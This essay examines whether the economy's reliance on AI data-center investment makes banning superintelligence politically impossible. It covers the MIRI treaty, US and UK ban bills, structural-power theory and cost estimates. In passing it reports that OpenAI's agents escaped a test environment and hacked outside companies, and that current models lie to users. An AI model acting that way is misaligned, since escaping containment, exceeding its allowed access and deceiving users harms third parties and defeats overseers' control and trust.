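# Economic dependence on AI capital spending as a barrier to banning superintelligence

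## Background: AI capital spending and proposals to ban superintelligence

AI capital spending is the money that companies put into long-lived assets for artificial intelligence: data centers, the chips and networking equipment inside them, and the power supply they need. It excludes running costs such as salaries and electricity bills. The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on these assets, enough to contribute noticeably to US economic growth. Over the same few years, proposals to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks, have moved from research institutes into the US Congress and the British Parliament. Some observers think these proposals have already failed because too much of the economy depends on AI investment for any government to outlaw the technology that many of the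 investors are paying for.

### What the money buys and who spends it

Most of the spending comes from hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta that build and run very large data centers. They use part of the computing power for their own products, and those that sell cloud services rent much of the rest to AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratories sign contracts for capacity years ahead, which can lead to a lot of construction that never appears as an asset on their books.

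Chips are usually the largest cost of a data center, and very few firms can supply them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, according to the *Summary* of a treaty proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Builders, electrical suppliers and utilities receive much of the rest of the money. Hyperscalers used to pay for nearly all of this spending out of profits. They now borrow as well, so bondholders, banks and private lenders also have a stake in the data centers.

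The full text of the same proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), puts the cost of sixteen Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of recent years, at about $500,000, or some $31,000 each. At that price, the chips for a data center with 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, excluding the building and the grid connection.

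The chips are used for both training, the computation that creates a model, and inference, the computation that runs the finished model for its users. Engineers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025, the first being OpenAI's GPT-4. Much of the hardware can do both training and inference, so an owner who loses the right to train large models can still sell inference if enough customers want it.

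### Four policies that people confuse

A ban on superintelligence is a legal prohibition on developing it, with no fixed end date. No company sells superintelligence today, but a legislature cannot sensibly wait until it exists to ban it. The law has to stop development earlier, and the earlier it does so, the more of the present industry it covers. A ban also affects spending by changing expectations, since some of today's data centers make financial sense only if much more capable models are developed to use them.

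A pause on frontier training is a halt or strong slowdown intended to be temporary. It idles the clusters that run the largest training jobs and weakens the case for ordering bigger ones, but inference on existing models continues to bring in revenue. How much capital spending a pause would stop therefore depends on the split between training and inference, and on how long investors expect the pause to last.

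Limits on chips or computing power restrict the inputs instead. A government can cap the size of a cluster, license chip sales or restrict exports, and these measures affect chipmakers and their suppliers first. The damage depends on the details of the policy. An export restriction can reduce Nvidia's foreign sales without affecting domestic construction, whereas a cap on domestic clusters would directly affect the hyperscalers.

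The fourth policy, a moratorium on building data centers, cuts AI capital spending most directly but does the least to prevent superintelligence. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would forbid building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes an AI safety law. Construction crews and local treasuries would lose income at once, while a laboratory with enough installed chips could keep training models. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that the moratorium would eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and billions of dollars in local tax revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The group's forecast does not apply to a law that forbids superintelligence but lets construction continue,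 although opponents of both can easily use the same numbers.

### The MIRI agreement

The most detailed design for a ban is the model treaty that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. Scher and colleagues want to delay superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The treaty has no end date, so it counts as a ban rather than a pause. They propose an international agreement because they estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council that decides by unanimous consent. A technical body under the council would track chips and inspect facilities.

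The treaty relies heavily on three training thresholds. Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would need approval and would have to accept monitoring. Above 10²³ FLOP, the treaty prohibits post-training, the further training that adapts an already trained model, and above 10²⁴ FLOP it prohibits all training. These thresholds are low enough to rule out training some models that anyone could download in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using both models because the treaty preserves access to existing AI.

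Chip tracking would help enforce the thresholds. Owners would have to move any cluster larger than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into a monitored facility. Sixteen chips is about what a well-funded university laboratory has. Clusters of that size could stay outside the system because they accumulate computation slowly. As a rough estimate, if each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate in practice, sixteen of them need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴.

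Under MIRI's proposed treaty, the owner of a large data center could keep it and continue running inference there, with inspectors present. But the facility would have to shut down if inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing, and chip factories would have to accept monitoring or close.

The research prohibitions may matter more for future spending. They cover training methods that would bring AI significantly closer to superintelligence or make training dramatically cheaper, techniques for spreading a training run over many sites, more powerful or efficient AI chips, and new ways of fabricating them. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation stay legal. Hyperscalers buy new chips so often partly because each generation outperforms the last, so freezing chip design would presumably slow purchases even by companies that only run inference. Investors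 also could not count on a quick reversal, because a country would have to give twelve months' notice to leave, and the other members could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such an agreement would have drawbacks, including costs to industry and financial markets, the loss of beneficial AI capabilities, and the loss of the American lead. They also concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. MIRI responds that governments have often lacked the will for a policy until a crisis or near miss created it.

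### The bills in Congress and Parliament

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

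"Most domains" is a lower bar than MIRI's "all cognitive tasks", and the sponsors' earlier outline set the bar lower still. That outline, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that can match humans across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that on the day they announced the plan, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Under the earlier wording, the ban would arguably have covered a product already on the market. The definition can therefore determine whether a ban would cost investors an existing business or only one they hope to have.

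The pause would begin immediately and apply to systems whose training takes 10²⁵ operations or more, ten times MIRI's ceiling. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. There is no deadline, so slow staffing would prolong the pause, whether or not the administration intended it. After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit its plans before development and obtain approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

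Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. He also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The scope of this clause is unclear from press accounts. Scher and colleagues describe current models that lie to their users despite their developers' efforts, so the clause, read literally, might cover systems already in wide use. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for regulators to watch, which would be a much milder rule than a ban.

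Under the bill, violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the "corporate death penalty". The bill had no number on the day it was introduced, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

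The British counterpart is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel brought to Parliament on September 8, 2026. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralize, circumvent or subvert the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. The draft contains no comparison with human intelligence and no training threshold.

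This definition seems narrower than the American one, but the draft also covers earlier stages of development. It would criminalize intentional or reckless work toward superintelligence, including activities designed to materially improve an AI system's ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human control. Automating AI research would be a separate offense. Government-designated suppliers of AI computing power would have to keep a register of their customers and report how they allocate capacity.

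Under the draft, individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could pay the greater of £18 million and 10 percent of worldwide turnover. After a conviction, the court would have to order the models and hardware involved to be forfeited and, unless it needed them as evidence, destroyed. A data center operator could therefore lose its hardware. Defendants charged with intentional development could not argue in their defense that the work was meant to produce benefits of any kind, presumably including economic ones.

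Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The government declined to back it but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). More than 70 members of the two houses then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government answered that a ban is not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

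### "Pacing the Frontier"

People inside the industry made a much milder request. In the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 28, 2026, 1,134 people at companies building frontier models warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" such research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

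The statement's signatories want governments to have the tools to slow or stop AI development, but they don't call for a ban or a pause, and they leave open when the tools should be used. Meeting their request would not by itself cancel a chip order or idle a data center. Economic costs would arise only if a government later used the tools.

The bills have no such cushion, and their sponsors know that resistance to them is partly economic. Sanders told Cappelletti that President Donald Trump was "mainly concerned about the economic implications of a slowdown". That is an opponent's reading of Trump's motives, but the concern is serious. If growth, share prices and pensions depend on AI capital spending, a government that stops the race to superintelligence may also cause a recession and then have to face the voters. Whether this makes a ban politically infeasible depends on how large the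 dependence is, who would bear the losses, and how much of the spending a ban would stop.

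## The case that economic dependence puts a ban out of political reach

The too-big-to-ban argument is about politics rather than ethics. Someone can believe that superintelligence might kill everyone and still expect no elected government to outlaw it, because voters would feel the cost long before they saw a benefit. The label "too big to ban" has little established use, and people who raise the economic stakes usually do so without it. Put as strongly as possible, the argument has six premises:

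1. AI capital spending supports a substantial part of US output and employment, including the jobs of people who build and equip data centers.
2. Shares in AI companies support household wealth. They also support consumption through the wealth effect, the change in household spending that follows a rise or fall in the value of what households own.
3. AI companies have borrowed heavily, so their losses would spread to bondholders, banks and private lenders, who might then lend less to everyone else.
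4. A ban would stop much of this spending and destroy much of the value of the shares and loans.
5. Voters punish governments for downturns.
6. The cost of a ban would come at once, while its benefit would be a disaster that never happens, which nobody can observe.

If all six are true, a government that banned superintelligence would lose votes at the next election over the economic harm and could point to no visible benefit. Politicians who foresee this will leave superintelligence legal, whatever they think of the danger.

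Premises 1 to 5 are empirical. For the first four, the size of the effects matters as much as their direction. The evidence for premise 5 comes from elections and past policies. Premise 6 is closer to a general truth about prevention, but it would weaken if an AI system caused a visible disaster before a ban, because voters would then know what the ban was for.

The argument can hold even if the economic premises are somewhat weak. If most of the money for data centers went to foreign suppliers, a halt in construction would cost the US economy less, but a crash in share prices could still cause a recession. The argument fails without premise 4, however, because dependence on AI restrains a government only to the extent that a ban would remove the things people depend on. People own Microsoft shares partly because of its office software, for example, and Microsoft could keep selling that software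 under a ban on superintelligence.

Even together, the premises show only that a ban would badly hurt the politicians who passed it, not that politicians would refuse to pass one. Cases such as the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, offer some evidence on whether they would refuse.

### Who makes the argument about AI

The bluntest version of this case appears in *More Was Possible*, Collier's September 2025 book review for the magazine Asterisk. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares. It proposes making it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier wrote that more mainstream AI safety organizations think MIRI dismisses useful research and instead promotes policies that nobody could put into practice and that "would tank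 the global economy" if anyone did.

That sentence contains two objections, and Collier gives no estimate for the economic one. A policy might be impossible to implement for reasons unrelated to economic damage, such as rivalry with China. The too-big-to-ban argument is stronger, because it requires that the damage itself make the policy impossible. Collier was also describing other people's opinion. Her own main objection to the book is its assumption that AI will leap suddenly to superintelligence. Requiring the owner of nine chips to accept inspectors would not by itself tank the economy. The damage would have to come from the limits on AI development that the inspectors enforce, and supporters of a ban dispute how large it would be.

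The July 2026 Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the economic and geopolitical stakes standing in the way of an AI slowdown as "enormous". It said that roughly 40 percent of the stock market depended on the AI narrative, and that a record one-third of US wealth depended on the same shares. The second figure may count all shares, not just AI-linked ones, in which case the AI-linked part would be closer to 13 percent of wealth (40 percent of one-third). The article was about a slowdown, a milder policy than a ban, and it gave equal weight to the fear of losing the lead to China.

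Investors have supplied several of the argument's premises without applying them to a ban. The fund manager Ruchir Sharma called the US economy "one big bet on AI" in a Financial Times column. Wilkins, in *The Entire Economy Now Depends on the AI Industry Not Fumbling*, reported Sharma's figures that AI accounted for 40 percent of US economic growth in 2025 and 80 percent of the gains in American shares. Sharma was worried that AI might fail to deliver, not that a government might forbid it.

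In *AI & US*, the investment strategist David Roche (2026) describes how the AI industry's debt could spread losses. He estimates that hyperscalers and AI laboratories carry $356 billion of long-term debt and $248 billion of lease liabilities. Off their balance sheets, they have about $900 billion more in lease commitments and $1.5 trillion in commitments to buy data centers and chips. In a typical deal, a hyperscaler guarantees the borrowing of a separate company, which buys chips and builds a data center. An AI laboratory then leases the data center for 15 or 25 years. Lenders set the interest rate according to the hyperscaler's financial strength, but the money to repay them has to come from sales of the laboratory's products. Roche was considering losses from a price war with cheaper Chinese models, but a ban that ruined the laboratory's prospects could also leave the hyperscaler to repay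 the debt.

None of these writers combines all six premises. Scher and colleagues, who want a ban, admit that their proposed treaty would hurt industry and financial markets, but they accept that damage for the sake of safety.

### How a ban differs from a bank rescue

"Too big to ban" echoes "too big to fail", the idea that a bank can be so entangled with the rest of the economy that the government must rescue it. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, the US government put $125 billion into the nine largest American banks, and the British government put $111 billion into two of Britain's largest banks, according to Culpepper and Reinke's *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*. Officials feared that further failures would spread through the financial system. People who fear a ban on superintelligence worry that it would set off a similar chain of losses.

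The politics of a ban would be nearly the reverse of those in 2008, though. In 2008 markets were already causing losses, which would have grown if the government had done nothing. A ban would cause losses that the government could have avoided by doing nothing. Voters would also find it easy to assign blame, since the law would have known sponsors and a known date.

Officials who defended the 2008 bank rescues could point to banks that were failing that week, while the sponsors of a ban would have to warn of a catastrophe that many voters would doubt was coming. The 2008 crisis also forced a decision within days. No comparable deadline forces a vote on superintelligence, so a politician can put it off for another year without voters seeing any harm.

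A government that causes a loss, unlike one reacting to a crash, can choose the timing and prepare support for lenders and workers in advance. That might make the recession milder, but the government would still have caused it.

Banks that expect a rescue have a reason to take more risk. AI companies would have a similar incentive if lawmakers accepted the too-big-to-ban argument. The more widely a company spread its shares and debts, the more people would lose from a ban and the safer the company would be from one, whether or not its managers intended this.

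### The theory of structural power

Political scientists call this the structural power of business. Companies influence policy, even without lobbying, because governments need their investment. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, wrote the classic account in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He argued that private companies make decisions of great public importance, such as where to build and which technology to use. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* explains that, in Lindblom's view, this gives business a privileged position because no national government can be indifferent to jobs, prices and growth. Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality* summarizes his later work as arguing that governments depend on the private sector for their legitimacy and fall when unemployment is high.

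Lindblom's article "The Market as Prison" (1982) describes how many reforms automatically bring their own punishment through unemployment or a sluggish economy. Farrelly's *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007) gives the example of a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. If employers respond by cutting jobs and moving capital abroad, the voters who wanted the reform end up worse off, so no party proposes it. This requires no conspiracy or threat. The problem arises because a market economy relies on inducement. A government can forbid a company to train a superintelligent model, but it cannot simply order the shareholders to build hospitals with the money instead. It has to make some other investment attractive to them.

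A ban on superintelligence fits this theory unusually well in one respect, because some fall in AI investment is the purpose of the law, whereas a minimum wage may or may not reduce investment as a side effect. It is uncertain how the rest of the economy would respond and whether the money would go into other projects at home.

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, tested the theory with a formal model and found it only partly correct. They concluded that governments can divide consumption between workers and owners in almost any way and still keep private investment going, provided they choose the right taxes and transfers.

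Suppose the government taxes profits at 50 percent but lets owners deduct everything they reinvest. An owner with $100 of profit can take it out of the company and keep $50 after tax, or reinvest the full $100, earn 10 percent, and take out $110 a year later, keeping $55. The owner therefore has $55 instead of $50 after a year's wait, which is the same 10 percent return as with no tax, so the tax takes half of what owners consume without making investment less attractive.

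Now suppose the government announces the tax today but starts collecting it next year. The owner can take out $100 now, free of tax, or reinvest it and keep $55 next year. Almost anyone would take the money now. Przeworski and Wallerstein found the same pattern in their model, where policies that do not harm investment once they are in force can still reduce it while investors wait for them. The state may therefore depend on capital during the transition, even if not afterward.

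Their reassuring result applies poorly to a superintelligence ban, because no tax deduction can make a company invest in something illegal. A government could at most encourage investment elsewhere. Their finding about anticipation is much more relevant. If investors came to expect a ban, they would cancel orders before Congress voted, and the government would face some of the economic damage before the ban became law. A long phase-in, the usual way to soften a law's economic harm, might therefore bring part of the slump forward. A bill that investors expect to fail should do little of this early damage.

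### Where the theory falls short

The theory of structural power has not predicted well what governments will do. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, observes that business often loses political battles and that earlier versions of the theory did not easily explain why. Pluralists, who think policy emerges from competition among many interest groups, criticized Lindblom for putting too much weight on structure; Duck of Minerva's *The Structural Power of Business* names David Vogel among them. The political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, whom Culpepper and Reinke quote, accept that the fear of disinvestment can keep some options off the agenda, but think that lobbying and other deliberate influence do more to decide specific laws.

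The bank rescues also show that banks and governments depend on each other. In 2008 the US Treasury wanted every major bank to take government capital, so that accepting it would not identify the weak ones. Jamie Dimon, the head of JP Morgan, told his board that the deal was "asymmetrically bad" for the bank, but JP Morgan accepted it. In Britain, healthy banks such as HSBC and Barclays refused government capital and raised money privately. Culpepper and Reinke attribute the difference to where the banks earned their money. The large American banks relied on the US market, where regulators could make business difficult for them for years, while a bank that earned most of its revenue abroad could defy its government. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, concludes that structural power does not determine outcomes, because large companies need access to markets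 that states control.

AI companies that need American customers, chips and electricity would be in a similar position to the American banks. An international agreement would give the government even more leverage by leaving the companies fewer places to go. But a government that forced hyperscalers to obey a ban could still lose the next election, because enforcement would not compensate the pension funds that own their shares or the electricians who were going to wire their next data centers. The 2008 case is therefore good evidence against the claim that companies could defy a ban, but only weak evidence against the claim that voters would punish one.

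### Whether delay raises the price

Some people conclude from this that a ban is urgent, because another year of construction will make it harder to pass. The best theoretical support for that claim comes from research on climate politics. In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, Colgan, Green and Hale describe a contest between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields, and owners of assets that it threatens, such as coastal property. They assume that more valuable assets give their owners more power, because the owners can spend more on lobbying and because policymakers hesitate to harm important assets even when nobody lobbies. A policy that protects one group's assets therefore makes that group stronger in the next political fight.

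They use the term "existential politics" for conflicts in which an owner might entirely lose something of central importance. The term fits a laboratory whose investors are paying for superintelligence better than Microsoft, which has other businesses.

Every new AI data center adds lenders, suppliers and local governments that would lose from a ban. Their influence helps keep policy favorable, which attracts more investment. Roche puts total US investment in AI since 2013 at more than $3.1 trillion. Owners who expect their influence to keep growing would also have little reason to accept compensation now. Colgan and colleagues describe the same difficulty with polluters, who have an incentive to refuse a deal if they expect a better one later.

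A ban on superintelligence also lacks the kind of business support that climate policy has. The move away from fossil fuels creates companies that profit from it, though *Existential Politics*, the University of Toronto's summary of Jessica Green's 2025 book, describes them as fewer and politically weaker than the owners of fossil fuel assets. A ban would create some work for inspectors and makers of monitoring equipment, but probably nothing on the scale of the solar industry.

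Still, the cost of a ban rises with each year of spending only if several conditions hold. One is that AI assets keep their value, but chips go out of date quickly. Suppose companies spend a steady $500 billion a year and their assets lose a fifth of their remaining value annually. The total value then levels off at $2.5 trillion ($500 billion divided by 0.2), where new purchases only replace the value that older assets lose. After that, the amount at risk grows only if annual spending grows.

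For the argument to hold, a ban would also have to destroy the value of the new assets. Oil reserves have few uses besides fossil fuels, but a data center can still run inference on models that remain legal. If companies shifted their spending from training toward inference, total investment could rise while the part that depends on superintelligence shrank. The claim that delay makes a ban harder would then be wrong even during a boom.

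Owners can also change sides. Colgan and colleagues note that some carmakers that used to resist climate policy came to support it once they hoped to profit from electric vehicles. A hyperscaler might likewise prefer a legal limit on the most advanced models to an expensive race it expected to lose. Colgan and colleagues also regard material interests as only a first approximation. Norway, for example, is rich in oil but still relatively favorable to climate policy.

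An industry's opponents can gain power too. As the damage from climate change becomes visible, the people it threatens organize, and something similar may be happening with AI. In July 2026 Axios reported that momentum for a pause or another way of pacing AI had reached a "historic tipping point", partly because OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Support for slowing AI thus grew during the investment boom, although many of those who want tools for a slowdown have not endorsed a ban.

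Finally, a market crash could lower the economic cost of a ban by leaving less value for it to destroy. Roche thinks American AI may be "too big not to fail", because investments this large need revenues that cheaper Chinese competitors could keep it from earning. But a government fighting a recession after a crash might be even less willing to outlaw the technology it was counting on for a recovery.

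## The case that the economic cost can be accepted or avoided

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence disagree about how much it would cost. Some expect serious economic damage and think it is worth bearing, while others expect modest damage because a ban could leave most useful AI in place. Two further economic arguments don't depend on any view about superintelligence. The first is that money and workers would move to other uses, and the second is that a stock market crash might destroy much of the value at stake before anyone passes a ban.

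### Weighing the cost against extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their proposal is neither easy nor cheap. According to Mowshowitz (2025), in *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer that humanity has done expensive and painful things before, such as winning the Second World War. They also expect the ban to make little difference to most people's daily lives. On this view, countries have already paid far more than a ban would cost, when less than extinction was at stake.

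The argument doesn't require certainty about the danger. Soares told Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), that if a downtown bridge had a 25 percent chance of collapsing, nobody would talk about the benefits of keeping it open. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely.

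The Stanford economist Charles Jones quantified a similar idea (Stanford GSB, 2026). US agencies generally value a statistical life at $10 million when they write safety rules. Removing a 1 percent risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per head (about $86,000). If a ban cut the risk of extinction only from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, it would still be worth $10,000 per person, or about 12 percent of a year's output, which is more than all but a few recessions cost.

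But the result depends heavily on how much a ban is assumed to reduce the risk. Someone who thinks it would reduce the risk by one in a million should be willing to pay $10. A review in Lawfare, a website about law and national security, called the book's central thesis unproven. The reviewer argued that the thesis depends on how hard it is to make AI pursue the goals people intend, whether an AI with other goals could overthrow humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

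The comparison with the war can persuade only people who accept the danger and also see no cheaper way to avoid it. Collier, whose review said that MIRI's policies would "tank the global economy", later wrote that she does see an unacceptably high chance that superintelligence would kill everyone. Mowshowitz recommends the book but doesn't endorse an immediate ban. He wants governments to build the ability to agree on a treaty and enforce it, in case they need one.

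The war is also a poor guide to the politics of a ban. Voters could see the enemy, and military orders created jobs, whereas a ban would cancel orders. A country that stopped alone would bear the economic cost without removing the danger. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, doesn't expect any single country to act. Its *Building the Pause Button* argues that the economic incentives are too strong, because the benefits of moving fast are local while the harm from neglecting safety falls on everyone.

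Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the temptation to keep going in a passage that Transformer's *Book Review* quotes, comparing AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the last, from $10 billion up to $1.25 trillion, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. They mean this as a reason to stop early, but it also shows why stopping gets harder, since a company on the $250 billion rung would be giving up another trillion dollars.

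Soares points to the ban on CFCs as evidence that countries can give up a profitable product. His colleague Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, warned that the CFC market was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a company's share value covers many years of expected profit. Scher roughly estimated that the AI industry is one and a half orders of magnitude, or about thirty times, larger than the CFC industry. He also thinks that superintelligence, unlike CFCs, could kill the people who build it, so a government that understood this would have less reason to want it.

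### Would a ban "tank" the economy?

In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a September 2025 blog post, a MIRI researcher asked Collier how international monitoring of chips would crash the global economy. Eight top chips cost more than $200,000, so hardly anyone outside the industry owns that many. The researcher conceded that Nvidia's share price would fall, and presumably those of other technology companies too. But those prices reflect profits that investors hope for, and missing out on them is different from becoming poorer.

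That distinction holds for a household that expects a $10,000 raise and doesn't get it, because the household is no poorer than last year. But if it has already borrowed against the raise, it will have trouble repaying the loan. The AI industry's debts and the wealth effect also depend on expected gains, so disappointed expectations can cause actual losses.

One commenter on the post guessed that AI accounted for more than 10 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and perhaps 20 percent of US growth. The commenter expected a large market crash and maybe a small recession, but wasn't sure that "tanking the global economy" was a fair description.

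Another reader thought it wasn't, because governments often adopt policies that reduce growth by a fifth, whereas Collier's phrase suggests damage so great that the policy is either impossible or obviously not worth it. Someone who accepts the book's premise should find the cost trivial.

A third commenter objected that the main economic harm would be to long-run growth. In this commenter's view, a ban would cut off the main source of the growth that investors expect, and slowing world growth by a couple of percentage points would keep much of humanity from reaching the living standards of rich countries. The commenter still thought a ban was plausibly worth it. Another reader was willing to call a 10 percent fall in the S&P 500 "tanking", but added that milder safety plans would probably have similar but less severe effects because they also slow AI down.

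These were guesses in a comment thread, and none of the commenters modeled a ban. A ban that made companies cut their spending sharply would also reduce growth by more than the "fifth" one commenter claimed, because investment adds to growth only while it is rising and subtracts from growth when it falls. Suppose that in a $30 trillion economy, AI capital spending rises from $400 billion to $500 billion, which adds about 0.3 percentage points to growth. If spending then stays at $500 billion, it adds nothing further. If it falls to $250 billion, it subtracts about 0.8 points, before any adjustment for imports.

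The long-run loss could be much larger. After twenty years, an economy that grows 1 percent a year would be about a third smaller than one that grows 3 percent. This assumes that more advanced AI would deliver the extra growth without a catastrophe.

I think many readers of the exchange would find the long-run argument the most troubling, but it does little to support the claim that a ban is politically impossible.

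 Voters are unlikely to punish a government for growth they never experienced. They would notice a crash in their pension accounts the same week.

### How much AI would stay legal

ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, all say people could keep using AI under a ban. They differ on how much new AI anyone could build.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute is the most optimistic. In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that "we may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of superintelligence. Developers would make AI more diverse and specialized instead of just bigger, and there would still be plenty of room for profitable startups. The chapter *Engineering the future* proposes prohibiting both superintelligence and uncontrollable artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across all cognitive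 domains) while building many other forms of AI. This prohibition would cover some systems less capable than superintelligence, but it would still leave a growing AI industry.

ControlAI takes a middle position. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour propose prohibiting superintelligence and regulating its "precursors", which include computing power and the AI systems people use today. They oppose a US-only ban on new data centers because, they argue, it would weaken the country without stopping superintelligence.

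Their international measures could cost more. They suggest export controls on countries that build data centers above a certain level, and sanctions or trade embargoes on countries that automate too much of their economy. A limit on automation could affect companies that have never trained a model. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour concede that a ban would at minimum significantly slow improvements in general-purpose AI, and that countries would forgo economic and military advantages.

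MIRI would leave the least room for AI development. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds are, so preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". But Soares told Bateman that nobody would have to give up ChatGPT, self-driving cars or relatively narrow medical AI, and that a ban would reduce companies' potential profits without affecting the average person.

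The amount of AI business that survives would depend heavily on whether a legislature followed Aguirre's plan, which would redirect the industry, or MIRI's, which would mostly freeze it where it is.

Even the promise to keep existing models holds only until someone trains a dangerous one. Scher said in August 2025 that regulators could ban large training runs and still allow inference because, to his knowledge, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model. Once someone had, regulators would need to draw the line elsewhere. Leahy and Alfour already describe Anthropic's Claude Mythos as superhuman at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. If regulators decided that such a model was too dangerous to run, the ban would remove an existing model as well as prevent future improvements.

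Enforcement could also make the ban broader than its supporters intend. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said on the podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that if the American and Chinese leaders wanted to stop AI training today, they could send inspectors into data centers. But this would be more disruptive than his preferred method, chips that can prove what they are doing, because inspectors couldn't see enough to separate permitted from forbidden uses in detail. He thinks most of the technology for such chips exists, but engineers still have to make it hard enough to tamper with. A ban that governments prepare for would therefore cost less than the same ban imposed in an emergency.

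Bourgon also sees nuclear power as a warning. He agreed with his host that governments had held it back, and called the result a tragedy because the risks didn't justify giving up so much. Fear of superintelligence could likewise hold back harmless AI, even under a carefully written law.

### Where the money and workers would go

Data center developers compete with factories and housing developers for electricians, and they borrow from many of the same lenders. If a ban led them to build less, lenders would have more money for other projects and interest rates would tend to fall. An apartment building that would earn 6 percent a year is not worth building when loans cost 7 percent, but it might be at 5 percent. The central bank could help by cutting its own rate. How much of the lost AI spending other projects would replace depends partly on how much AI spending had been crowding them out.

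Few people have the skills most specific to frontier AI. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book estimates that probably hundreds or low thousands of people can advance AI algorithms, although it allows that the number could be much higher. It suggests paying them to do other work, as the US government did with former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Paying 3,000 researchers $2 million each would cost $6 billion a year, which is small compared with the hundreds of billions that companies spend on data centers.

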